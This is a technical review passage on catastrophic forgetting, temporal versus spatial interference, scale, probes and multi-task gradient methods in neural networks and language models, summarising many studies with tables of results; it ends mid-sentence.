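To find out why chunking lowers accuracy, Lee and Storkey tracked the fifth, twentieth and fortieth chunks in sequences of 50. When training on each of these chunks ended, the network classified every image in the chunk correctly. Accuracy on those images then fell quickly to about the level of test accuracy, which kept rising. The perfect scores show that the network had trained long enough on each chunk, so Lee and Storkey attribute the lower final accuracy to forgetting.

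This decline differs from what happened to McCloskey and Cohen's network, which lost the ability to add ones. A perfect score on a chunk's own images partly reflects details specific to those images. When accuracy on them falls to the test level, the network is classifying them no better than images it has never seen. The only task here is classifying the 100 kinds of object, and the network kept getting better at it, so little of the decline counts as forgetting if forgetting means losing performance on an earlier task.

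The network nonetheless loses information that would have improved its final accuracy. For example, suppose a model has one weight and its input is always 1. Each target is the correct value plus a random error with a variance of 1, and each chunk contains 100 targets. Training to convergence on a chunk sets the weight to the average of that chunk's targets, whatever the weight was before, so after the tenth chunk the model retains nothing from the first nine. Its expected performance doesn't decline, because the expected squared error of the weight is 1/100 after every chunk, but joint training on all ten chunks would reduce that error to 1/1,000.

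In this example, averaging the ten weights saved at the end of each chunk gives exactly the result of joint training. Lee and Storkey prove that for linear models in general, such an average gets closer to the solution for all the data as the chunks get larger. In their image networks, averaging all the weights in this way raised accuracy at the smallest chunk sizes by 8.22 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.73 on Tiny ImageNet. The averaged networks also stayed more accurate on old chunks than on test images long after training on those chunks had ended. Plain training therefore discards some useful information, but the averaged networks were still much less accurate than jointly trained ones.

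*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as a loss of information, whether or not performance falls. By that definition, the one-weight model forgets nine tenths of its data. The paper also reports an experiment in which a small network learned to recognize two classes, one after the other. The network forgot throughout training, but forgetting rose sharply at the switch between classes. So even under this broad definition, a shift can make forgetting considerably worse.

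Chunking can also cause a brief drop in performance. With ten chunks, Lee and Storkey saw this stability gap at the start of new chunks in nearly every experiment. *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap* (2024) reports it even when the network trains jointly on old and new data of the same kind.

### Features that no single piece reveals

A network trained on data in sequence might perform worse than one trained on all the data together, even if it forgot nothing. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, compare learning to assembling a puzzle, which is easier with all the pieces in view. Suppose one feature would be useful for all the data, but a simpler one is enough for the first chunk. The network will tend to learn the simpler feature. On the second chunk, it may find another shortcut that works only there. It could then remember both shortcuts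 perfectly and still not have learned the general feature. Hess and colleagues call the benefit of seeing the data together the co-observation effect.

They compared four ways of training:

- **Offline joint training** uses all the data from the start.
- **Incremental joint training** proceeds in stages, and each stage uses all the data that have arrived so far.
- **The ensemble** comes from a network trained on one chunk after another. After each chunk, the researchers save a copy, and the test uses the features of all the copies together.
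- **Naive sequential training** is the same process, but the test uses only the final network.

Each test used a linear probe trained on all the data, so drift in the network's own output layer did not affect the results. Hess and colleagues attribute the difference between the ensemble and naive training to forgetting, because the saved copies still contain every feature the network had at the end of each stage. They attribute the difference between incremental joint training and the ensemble to missing co-observation, and the remaining difference, between offline and incremental joint training, to loss of plasticity.

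In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the first task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the second was to tell digits up to 4 from larger ones in noisy images. The test was to tell odd digits from even ones in noisy images, which combined the first task's question with the second task's noise. The ensemble did better than naive training, and both kinds of joint training did better still. The sequentially trained network had learned to cope with noise, but this ability did not transfer well to the odd-or-even question.

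Hess and colleagues removed the shift in their main experiments by splitting CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 (100 classes of larger photographs) into four random chunks. Some networks learned from labels, and others learned without them, using either Barlow Twins or I-JEPA. Barlow Twins trains a network to give matching features to two altered versions of an image. I-JEPA trains a network to predict the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts.

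| Training data and method | Naive | Ensemble | Incremental joint | Offline joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with labels | 64.64% | 70.39% | 74.29% | 75.18% |
| ImageNet-100, with labels | 78.27% | 80.55% | 82.75% | 83.68% |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 69.25% | 71.25% | 73.50% | 76.42% |
| ImageNet-100, I-JEPA | 53.83% | 59.82% | 62.64% | 69.35% |

By this measure, forgetting accounted for a loss of 2.0 to 6.0 points and missing co-observation for a loss of 2.2 to 3.9. The two losses were about equal on ImageNet-100 with labels and with Barlow Twins, but forgetting caused a clearly larger loss in the other two cases. The gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training was similar when ImageNet-100 was split into 8 or 12 chunks.

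### Whether an ensemble stands in for perfect memory

The co-observation figures depend on the assumption that the ensemble performs like a single network that forgets nothing. Accuracy on a chunk's training images never fell in later stages, so the ensemble does keep what it has learned in that sense. But it also has an advantage over a single network, because its four copies provide four times as many features. Reducing these to the original number made almost no difference for networks trained with labels. For I-JEPA, it lowered accuracy by a point, which would make the co-observation gap larger.

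In another respect, the ensemble is at a disadvantage, because its second copy developed from a network that was already forgetting the first chunk, and later copies had lost still more. A network with perfect memory could have built new features on intact old ones, whereas the probe can only combine the features each copy had. Hess and colleagues checked whether this mattered by building ensembles from networks trained with distillation, which penalizes a network for departing from the outputs or features of an earlier version of itself. These ensembles did little or no better than the original ones. This result makes poor transfer between chunks a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because networks trained with distillation still forget some of what they learned.

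The ensemble preserves features, but a learner that preserved all the relevant information in the data would not need to see the chunks together. Lee and Storkey give the example of Bayesian linear regression, which reaches the same solution however the data are divided, because it keeps a running record of how the inputs correlate. That record needs space proportional to the square of the number of weights, which is far too much for a large network. On the broader definition that Sanati and colleagues use, the harm from not seeing the chunks together may therefore be another consequence of forgetting. On the narrower definition, it is a separate problem, because the network can't forget features it never learned.

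### Replay, distillation and co-observation

Hess and colleagues argue that replay both prevents forgetting and restores co-observation, because it mixes old images into each batch. On ImageNet-100, networks trained with labels reached 80.55% accuracy when about 15% of each earlier chunk was stored, level with the ensemble. Storing 30% raised accuracy to 81.27%. They describe replay at this level as closing half the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training, and say the results hold for all three methods. By their figures, however, replay closed 33% of the gap with labels, 60% with Barlow Twins and 14% with I-JEPA. The I-JEPA gain was smaller than the measurement uncertainty, and with 15% storage I-JEPA was still three points below the ensemble.

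Hess and colleagues also claim that distillation only retains knowledge, since it never shows the network old and new data together. Consistent with this, distillation with labels reached 79.93%, slightly below the ensemble. With Barlow Twins, however, it reached 72.07%, which is 0.82 points above the ensemble and closes more than a third of the gap to incremental joint training. Either distillation provides some of the benefit they attribute to co-observation, or the ensemble's accuracy is lower than a network could achieve through good retention alone. In both cases, the four-way comparison separates forgetting from missing co-observation less clearly than it appears to.

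### Dividing the temporal gap

The two sets of experiments give a rough breakdown of the temporal gap, measured here as lost accuracy on CIFAR-100. Plain sequential training on ten class tasks loses 64.3 points. The shift adds 53.9 of these (84%), and chunking accounts for the other 10.4 (16%). In the four-chunk experiment by Hess and colleagues, about 55% of the loss from chunking came from forgetting, 37% from missing co-observation and 8% from loss of plasticity. If the same proportions applied to ten chunks, chunking would contribute about 9% of the whole temporal gap through forgetting, 6% through missing co-observation and 1% through loss of plasticity.

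The smaller percentages are only illustrative, because the experiments used different numbers of chunks, and one tested complete networks while the other tested features with a probe. The estimate for missing co-observation is probably too low. Under a class shift, a network never sees classes from different tasks together, so training does little to make it learn the features that distinguish them. Any accuracy lost this way is included in the 84% attributed to the shift. Hess and colleagues do not claim that missing co-observation generally does as much damage as forgetting. Measuring its effect under a class shift would require running their four-way comparison on class tasks.

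## The view that little is really lost and large models mostly escape

Large language models are trained in stages. Pretraining teaches them to predict text from a huge and varied collection. Developers then fine-tune them on examples of good answers and often finish with reinforcement learning. The data change greatly between stages, yet the finished models keep most of what they learned in pretraining. In a May 2026 essay, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that such training "simply would not work" if these models suffered substantial catastrophic interference. Lampinen gives two main reasons for thinking that studies of small networks made forgetting look more fundamental than it is: much of the knowledge that seems lost survives inside the network, and scale and pretraining reduce interference.

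In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting in nearly 30 combinations of model and training method. An average score can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers offset lost ones. They therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far less than the continual-learning literature had led them to expect. After instruction tuning, it was highest for questions about culture and general knowledge.

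This supports Lampinen's premise, but most of the models were public releases, and developers tend to release versions that work. Their training also includes protections against forgetting. Lampinen mentions intermediate stages that smooth the change in data, penalties on KL divergence (how far the model's outputs have moved from the original model's), and methods that update only some of the weights. With such protections, a model can do well even if it would otherwise forget a great deal.

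### Knowledge that survives inside the network

A network can lose its accuracy on a task and still hold the information the task needs. If new training only shuffled features among the hidden units that feed the output layer, the old output weights would be applied to the wrong features and accuracy would collapse, but no feature would be missing. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* and use linear probes to look for such information. They trained image networks on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, then tested them on the first task.

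| Network | Own accuracy, just after task 1 | Own accuracy, after all ten tasks | Probe accuracy, after all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| 18 layers, four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| 101 layers | 82.9% | 19.8% | 67.9% |
| 18 layers, with replay | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

In the first network, the probe recovered 44 of the 61 points of lost accuracy. But it scored 11 points higher when the network had trained with replay, so plain sequential training had damaged the features as well as the output layer.

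Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced most of the change to the layers nearest the output. They trained three types of image network on two tasks of five classes each, with separate output layers. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely affected how well the networks learned it. Restoring the highest layers' old weights after the second task raised accuracy on the first task significantly, while restoring the lowest layers' old weights helped much less.

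Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment with probes. One network's accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 64%. Activity in its last block of layers changed greatly, with a similarity of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the accuracy of a probe on that block fell by only 5.7 points, and the accuracy of probes on earlier blocks changed by little more than a point in either direction.

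### What a probe measures

Researchers train a probe on the old task's data, which is no longer available to the network. The probe's accuracy therefore measures how well someone with that data could recover the old task, not how well the network can still perform it unaided.

A high probe score also doesn't prove that the network retained the information from the old task. In an online version of the ten-task experiment, where the network sees each image only once, the 18-layer network scored 18.6% on the first task right after learning it. Nine tasks later, a probe scored 39.8% on the same task. The network can't have retained the extra accuracy from its original training, so the probe must have used features that later tasks had improved, or learned much of the task from the old data. A useful control would be a probe on a network that had never trained on the first task.

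*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites a similar warning from van de Ven and colleagues, so it combines probes with other tests, including one that resets the classifier. Dismissing small losses too quickly is also risky. Hess and colleagues found in 2024 that even seemingly mild forgetting, as measured by probes, made continual learning of features less effective.

### Spurious forgetting in language models

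Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a test that a probe-like learner could not pass by learning the task from scratch. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. A language model read statements about 100,000 of them and then learned to answer questions about the same people. When it next learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

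The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. Because the facts were arbitrary, retraining on one half could not teach the model the answers to the other. Accuracy still returned to nearly 100% for the copy taken at step 150, and to 96% for the copy taken at the end of training. The model had kept almost all the facts but lost the ability to produce them when asked. This is the best evidence for Lampinen's claim that knowledge survives.

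Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, but it still lowers performance. Without retraining, the model's accuracy ended at 11%. Storing and replaying 20% of the old data kept accuracy at 77%. Freezing the lowest layers and stopping early kept it at 44%, the best result without old data.

That remedy involves the opposite end of the network from the one Ramasesh and colleagues identified, so forgetting does not always arise at the same end. In the language model, the critical changes were in the lowest layers, including the input embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers. The tasks may explain the difference. Ramasesh's second task introduced new classes, which mainly involve a network's later layers, whereas Zheng's used familiar kinds of questions about unfamiliar names, which the lowest layers process first.

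Another of Zheng's experiments is less convincing. The chat model Llama 2 fell from 100% to 0% on a safety test after training on ten examples that changed how it described its own role. Training on refusals of ten harmful requests brought its score back to about 99%. But refusing is a simple pattern that a capable model might learn from ten examples, so the recovery does not show that the original safety training had survived.

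### How long hidden knowledge lasts

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tracked behavior and internal knowledge over much longer training. Their models learned an artificial language whose rules let each symbol expand in several equivalent ways, and were then fine-tuned on text built from only half of those rules. The models soon stopped producing expressions that followed the omitted rules, but still interpreted such expressions correctly in text. This understanding also decayed, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

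The learning rate η helps to explain the delay. The models trained with Adam, which moves each weight by roughly η per step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, it moves only about η√t. Reaching a given distance d then takes

t ≈ d/η for a steady push, and t ≈ (d/η)² for random steps

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore delay an effect of steady gradients tenfold and an effect of random errors a hundredfold. Across three learning rates, the delay in losing behavior matched the prediction for steady gradients, while the delay in losing understanding matched the one for random errors. When Luo and colleagues changed the loss function so that it no longer made already rare expressions even less likely, understanding decayed just as before.

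Gradient noise can erase knowledge after the behavior that used it has disappeared. A penalty on moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented this erasure, and weight decay could speed it up.

The same sequence occurred in a small model that trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100. If French text returned before the model's internal representations of French began to decay, it recovered at once. Once the decay had begun, it relearned French much less readily. In coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation between the two stages only in limited cases. Where the stages are separate, whether forgetting counts as "spurious" depends on when the model is tested.

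### Width and pretraining

The evidence that size helps goes back to small image networks. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, trained networks of different widths on five tasks of rotated digits and on 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each. They also report accuracy after joint training, so the temporal gap can be calculated, here in percentage points:

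| Tasks and network | Joint training | Sequential training | Temporal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, 32 units per layer | 91.2% | 65.9% | 25.3 |
| Rotated digits, 2,048 units per layer | 94.0% | 75.2% | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-100, standard width | 81.4% | 47.1% | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-100, eight times as wide | 84.8% | 59.7% | 25.1 |

Widening the networks closed about a quarter of the gap in both cases. Adding layers did not help and sometimes made forgetting worse. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular.

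Mirzadeh and colleagues also show that capacity alone can't account for forgetting. A two-layer network without nonlinear units can represent exactly the same functions as a one-layer linear model, but they construct a pair of tasks on which gradient descent makes only the two-layer network forget.

Widening a network does not always reduce visible forgetting. In Davari's experiment, quadrupling the width raised the network's own final accuracy on the first task by only 0.4 points, though probe accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

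Davari and colleagues report that Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found no benefit from enlarging networks trained from scratch. Pretrained networks did forget less as they grew, according to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), perhaps because their internal representations became closer to perpendicular. The same paper cites work that attributes the benefit of pretraining to flatter regions of the loss.

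Lampinen's essay also draws on a recent preprint, apparently *Why Larger Models Learn More* by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), which Lampinen co-authored. The researchers trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text and inserted a rare artificial task, in one experiment as 100 examples every 100 batches. Small models learned a little from each insertion and lost it before the next, while larger models kept enough to build on. In a model with 20 million weights, gradients from ordinary text often happened to align with the direction that mattered for the rare task, with an average cosine of 0.10. With a billion weights, the average was below 0.0001. However, the task kept returning throughout training, so the experiment shows retention across short gaps, not after a permanent change of data.

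### Larger language models since 2025

In several newer measurements, larger models also forgot less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress during fine-tuning, while larger ones kept more. Mixing in just 1% of pretraining data reduced the forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), forgetting in one family of models fell from 3.1 nats with 160 million weights to 0.10 nats with 12 billion. A rise in loss of 3.1 nats means that the model gives the correct next word, or piece of a word, about 4.5% of its former probability, and a rise of 0.10 nats means about 90%.

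But every model in that comparison was trained on the same amount of new data, so the large ones received much less data per weight. With more new data, large models forgot too. The paper concludes that forgetting at scale is "deferred rather than absent".

Other studies find no benefit from size. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions, and all three had lost a substantial part of their earlier abilities by the time they reached high accuracy. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting, except in a few abilities such as citing sources, where small models did worse. Harmon and colleagues usually saw less forgetting in larger models, but they cite *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs During Continual Fine-tuning* (2025), which found that larger models forgot more, with scores on a broad knowledge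 test dropping by about 10%.

Part of the disagreement may come from how much each model had to lose. Harmon and colleagues estimate that a model with accuracy a on questions with k options genuinely knows this share of the answers:

(ka − 1) / (k − 1)

On multiple-choice questions with four options, an accuracy of 40% implies that the model can answer 20% of the questions without guessing, and an accuracy of 85% implies 80%. The stronger model can forget four times as much, so a small model may look stable because it had learned little.

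The amount of forgetting also depends heavily on the tasks. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports forgetting scores below 2.3 for four models with 7 to 13 billion weights on one sequence of tasks, though other sequences caused more forgetting. By contrast, *Forget About It* (2025) trained models with 3 and 11 billion weights on a series of text-generation tasks, and after 2,000 steps their loss on the first task was of the same order as that of a model never trained on it.

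In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) propose that forgetting depends on spare capacity, the room a model has left after pretraining, which would explain many of these results. They pretrained models with 6 million weights on different amounts of text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. The models pretrained on more text forgot more. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. Developers often train small models far longer than usual because small models are cheap to run, in some cases on 60,000 words or word pieces per weight, so many models in daily use may have little room to spare.

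Spare capacity also seems to matter in the opposite problem, where early training hampers later learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026) found in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* that this effect almost disappeared in very wide image networks but persisted in language models with up to a billion weights, where larger models were also trained on more data.

### What new training adds is the first to go

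Large pretrained models can still lose newly learned skills. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied four models that both interpret and generate images. The models learned seven understanding tasks in turn, including questions about medical images and driving scenes. By the end, they scored lower on these tasks than they had just after training on each one. The average drop ranged from 4.7 points for BAGEL to 10.4 points for Chameleon.

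Image generation declined much more when the models had to learn new subjects. Each model learned to draw 19 specific subjects in sequence, from 6 to 10 pictures of each. By the end, an automatic score for drawings of the earliest subjects had fallen by 84% to 90%. In BAGEL, the score for the first subject fell from 0.81 to 0.09. Its pictures still looked plausible but no longer showed the right subject. Scores for resemblance to the original pictures fell less, from 0.80 to 0.51 in Chameleon and from 0.71 to 0.23 in BAGEL.

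The collapse affected only these personalized images. The models' general ability to generate images, which came largely from pretraining, changed little. Wang and colleagues suggest that a subject learned from a handful of pictures is easy to overwrite, while the understanding tasks had large training sets and drew on widely shared features.

The understanding tasks followed a similar pattern. In one model, JanusPro, a task that had gained 1.6 points from training lost 0.1, while a task that had gained 45.8 lost 17.3, about 38% of the improvement. The average loss can therefore be small even when a model loses much of what it learned from new training. This matters for Lampinen's argument because the success of staged training mostly shows that abilities from pretraining survive, and a system that keeps learning must also retain what it learned recently.

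### What scale does to the effect of a shift

In the two-task linear formula, forgetting is ½c²e², where c is the overlap between the tasks and e is the change that the new data require. Wider networks have gradients that are closer to perpendicular, so c is smaller. The same shift then causes less forgetting, but it is still what turns the overlap into forgetting. Mirzadeh's widest digit network still scored lower when it learned the five tasks in sequence (75.2%) than when it learned them together (94.0%).

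Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models of many sizes on mathematical text, with and without a penalty for changing their outputs on old data. The penalty reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did. It worked about equally well when the model had written the "old data" itself, so a language model can generate its own replay data.

Their experiments also show a limit to such remedies. A model with 6 million weights and ordinary pretraining could learn Spanish under this penalty without getting worse at English. A model of the same size that had trained on about 850 times as much text got somewhat worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, because it lacked the capacity to do well at both. This is spatial interference, and mixing the two languages during training would not remove it. Spare capacity therefore affects which kind of interference remains when old data are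 mixed back in.

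## How much do tasks harm each other when trained together?

If temporal interference is the main problem, the spatial gap must be small by comparison, so that joint training costs each task little.

### The "what and where" simulations

Primate brains identify objects along one visual pathway and locate them along another. *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?* (Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn, 1989) trains small networks to do both jobs at once, to test whether this division makes learning easier. Each network has 25 input units, arranged in a five-by-five grid. Each of the 81 images shows one of nine shapes in one of nine positions. Nine output units indicate the shape ("what") and another nine the position ("where").

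In some networks, every hidden unit fed all 18 outputs. In others, one group of hidden units fed the shape outputs and a second group fed the position outputs. The divided networks learned better, but only when both groups had enough units.

Bullinaria tested in 2002 whether evolution would produce this division by itself. Each of the 200 networks in the population started with random weights and made two passes through the images per simulated year. Networks with many errors tended to die, and those with few tended to have offspring. The offspring inherited, with mutations, the number of hidden units serving each task, the learning rates and the range of the starting weights.

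Separate modules evolved when the networks learned by squared error, as in the 1989 study. With cross-entropy, now the usual loss for classification, almost every hidden unit came to serve both tasks. The shared networks also learned faster, typically making their last error between the ages of 8 and 16, compared with 13 to 23 for the modular ones.

In a later and longer study, Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, traced the difference to how strongly each loss corrects a wrong answer. The outputs in these networks lie between 0 and 1. The slope of the loss with respect to an output unit's total input is

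(y − d) y(1 − y) for squared error, and y − d for cross-entropy

where y is again the actual output and d the desired one. Suppose the desired output is 1, but an update for the other task has pushed the actual output down to 0.01. Cross-entropy gives a slope of −0.99. Squared error gives about −0.01, because the factor y(1 − y) is close to zero at both ends of the range, including the wrong end. The correction is a hundred times weaker exactly where the network most needs it, so under squared error the damage that one task does to another is slow to heal.

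Bullinaria confirmed this by adding 0.1 to the factor y(1 − y) to keep it from vanishing. Shared networks then evolved under squared error too, and learned almost as fast as with cross-entropy. The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of architecture. Cross-entropy networks that Bullinaria forced into separate modules still learned faster on average than networks of either design that used ordinary squared error.

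The two tasks and the shared hidden units were the same throughout, so part of the spatial interference in the earlier simulations must have come from the training method. Shared units still received conflicting updates under cross-entropy, but training corrected the resulting errors quickly enough for sharing to be a net benefit.

Bullinaria found limits to that result in *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems* (2006). As Bullinaria removed connections between the layers, fewer hidden units served both tasks, and almost none did once less than half of the possible connections remained. The choice of tasks also mattered. When networks had to classify points in a square in two different ways at once, a shared network evolved for one pair of classifications as long as connections were plentiful. For another pair, modules evolved at every level of connectivity, even with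 cross-entropy available. Bullinaria found no general rule for predicting which design will evolve. The master's thesis *Modularity as a Solution to Spatial Interference in Neural Networks* (2012) suggests one factor, reporting that interference occurs when two outputs with little correlation depend on the same structures.

All of Bullinaria's simulations rewarded fast learning. Shared and modular networks both finished training with no errors on the 81 images, so the spatial gap at that point was zero whichever design evolved.

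### Gradient conflict and gradient surgery

Researchers who train larger networks on many tasks usually look for spatial interference in the gradients. Two tasks conflict at a given step if the inner product of their gradients is negative. The larger gradient can then move the weights in a direction that harms the other task.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed cutting the conflict out. When g_A · g_B is negative, their method, PCGrad, replaces A's gradient with

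g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

When the gradients of two tasks, g_A and g_B, conflict, the method removes the part of g_A that points against g_B, leaving the modified g_A perpendicular to g_B. It does the same to g_B, using the original g_A, and then adds the two results. It leaves gradients that do not conflict unchanged.

Take g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (−0.6, 0.8), whose inner product is −0.6. Surgery turns them into (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8), which add up to (0.64, 1.28). The plain sum is (0.4, 0.8). Surgery has made the step 60% longer but has not changed its direction at all, and the same happens whenever two conflicting gradients are equally long. If their lengths differ, the step also turns towards the shorter one. For two tasks, the result is always a weighted sum of the original gradients, in which the weight of g_A is

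1 + |g_A · g_B| / ‖g_A‖²

A developer could get much the same effect by adjusting the learning rate and giving the weaker task's loss more weight.

Yu and colleagues found that gradient surgery (PCGrad) substantially improved learning. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) raises doubt about why it helped. With more than two tasks, PCGrad removes conflicts one pair at a time, and in practice it works well only if the order of the pairs is random. This suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right. The proof that PCGrad converges covers only two tasks with convex losses.

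Gradient surgery cannot reconcile contradictory targets either. In the earlier example with one weight and targets of 1 and −1, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions everywhere between the two solutions. Surgery therefore reduces both to zero, and training stops wherever the weight is. Plain joint training would move it to the best compromise, 0.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared gradient surgery and several similar methods with plain joint training, which adds up the task losses. On Multi-MNIST, a benchmark with two digit-recognition tasks, the confidence intervals of all the methods overlapped over ten runs. Across their image and reinforcement learning benchmarks, no method consistently beat the plain sum once it was trained with standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping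 early or randomly switching off units.

Kurin and colleagues also give reasons why earlier papers reported an advantage for the special methods. Several of those papers gave results on validation data, which makes overfitting easier to miss, and results varied considerably between runs. Kurin and colleagues' analysis suggests that the special methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do. Gradient surgery needs a separate gradient for every task, so the computation grows with the number of tasks, whereas training on the plain sum needs only one backward pass.

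*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) also found, in large experiments on language and vision, that ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses could match the special methods. This is easier to understand given that gradient surgery on two tasks amounts to reweighting them.

These findings are evidence against the view that gradient conflict is a major obstacle that better optimizers could remove, but they do not measure the spatial gap. A method may fail to beat plain joint training because the tasks do each other little harm, or because the method cannot undo the harm. Measuring the gap requires a comparison with networks trained on one task each, and Kurin and colleagues found that earlier studies disagreed on this comparison. In reinforcement learning, for example, one study found that joint training performed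 better than separate training, and another found that it performed worse. Kurin and colleagues took this as a sign that the studies ran their evaluations differently.

### All three training runs in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on written instructions paired with good answers, usually for many tasks at once. In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied interference between 15 such tasks, including question answering, summarization and recognizing a text's sentiment. They used six models with 2 to 9 billion weights and at most 1,000 training examples per task. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure accuracy on the sentiment tasks and, on the others, how closely an answer's wording matches a reference.

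The study includes joint training and sequential training in five orders, and it reports how much better or worse joint training did than training on each task alone. These results are enough to calculate both gaps, which the table gives for LoRA, a method that trains only added weights.

| Model | Separate | Joint | Sequential | Spatial gap | Temporal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.88 | 54.22 | 47.08 | 1.66 | 7.14 |
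| Qwen3-4B | 54.55 | 53.31 | 48.54 | 1.24 | 4.77 |
| Llama3-8B | 53.60 | 52.58 | 44.88 | 1.02 | 7.70 |
| Llama3-3B | 50.30 | 50.07 | 45.14 | 0.23 | 4.93 |
| Gemma2-9B | 56.51 | 55.16 | 46.80 | 1.35 | 8.36 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.02 | 51.72 | 43.16 | 1.30 | 8.56 |

The spatial gap averages 1.1 points and the temporal gap 6.9, about six times as large. Joint training did worse than separate training in all six models, so the spatial gap is probably real, but it is not much larger than the variation between runs. The spatial gap for Llama3-3B could easily be zero.

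Wang and colleagues found that each task shared most of the neurons and weights it activated with other tasks, and some with all 14, so a lack of overlap cannot explain the small gap. Their introduction says that joint training inevitably produces conflicting gradients, but they found that the tasks' gradients had the same sign on most shared weights, and that only a small fraction of weights received both positive and negative gradients. This agreement may not last through training, as the two-weight example showed, but it is consistent with the small loss in performance.

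The study also tested three existing methods that try to keep tasks apart by giving them separate or perpendicular sets of added weights. In joint training, they scored between 0.9 points below and 0.4 points above plain LoRA. This is close to what Kurin and Xin had found earlier for optimizers.

Wang and colleagues' method, BADIT, splits the strongest components of the model's existing weights into eight groups, which the tasks share in different combinations. It keeps regrouping the components so that the gradients of different groups stay nearly perpendicular. Joint training with BADIT scored 1.4 to 2.2 points higher than joint training with LoRA. It also scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than separate training with BADIT, so the spatial gap was slightly negative.

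Sequential training with BADIT still scored 3.3 to 9.0 points below joint training. This temporal gap averaged 5.8 points, compared with 6.9 for LoRA, so removing the spatial interference in these models did little to reduce forgetting.

### Joint and sequential reinforcement learning on the same nine tasks

*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable case for joint training. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a widely used method for teaching language models to reason. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, because the question is far too easy or too hard, the question contributes no gradient.

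Ramesh and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on three families of puzzles, each in an easy, a medium and a hard version. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it must work out from a list of clues who has which property. In the ARC tasks, it sees three examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new case. Joint training ran for 720 steps on all nine tasks. Sequential training ran for 240 steps on each family in turn, in two orders.

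The paper's main measure was accuracy on the model's worst task of the nine. The figures below for the two plain joint methods are approximate, because they are calculated from the paper's reported improvements over those methods.

| Training method | Accuracy on the worst task |
|---|---|
| Joint, plain GRPO | about 30% |
| Joint, DAPO | about 40% |
| Best of the sequential runs | 41.1% |
| Joint, Multi-Task GRPO | 46.3% |

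DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards questions which produce no gradient. Multi-Task GRPO, the paper's own method, also shifts training towards tasks where the model performs poorly or improves slowly.

By this measure, the temporal gap can be positive or negative. The best sequential run was 5 points behind the best joint run, about level with joint DAPO and 11 points ahead of plain joint GRPO. The comparison somewhat favors sequential training because it uses the best of four runs (two task orders, each with GRPO and DAPO). Worst-task accuracy also doesn't capture forgetting on tasks that stay above the minimum, and Ramesh and colleagues did see accuracy on earlier task families fall after each switch. They didn't train a separate model for each task, so the spatial gap is unknown.

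What the figures do show is how badly plain joint training can serve some of its tasks. A simpler experiment with three tasks, the medium versions of each family, points to the reason:

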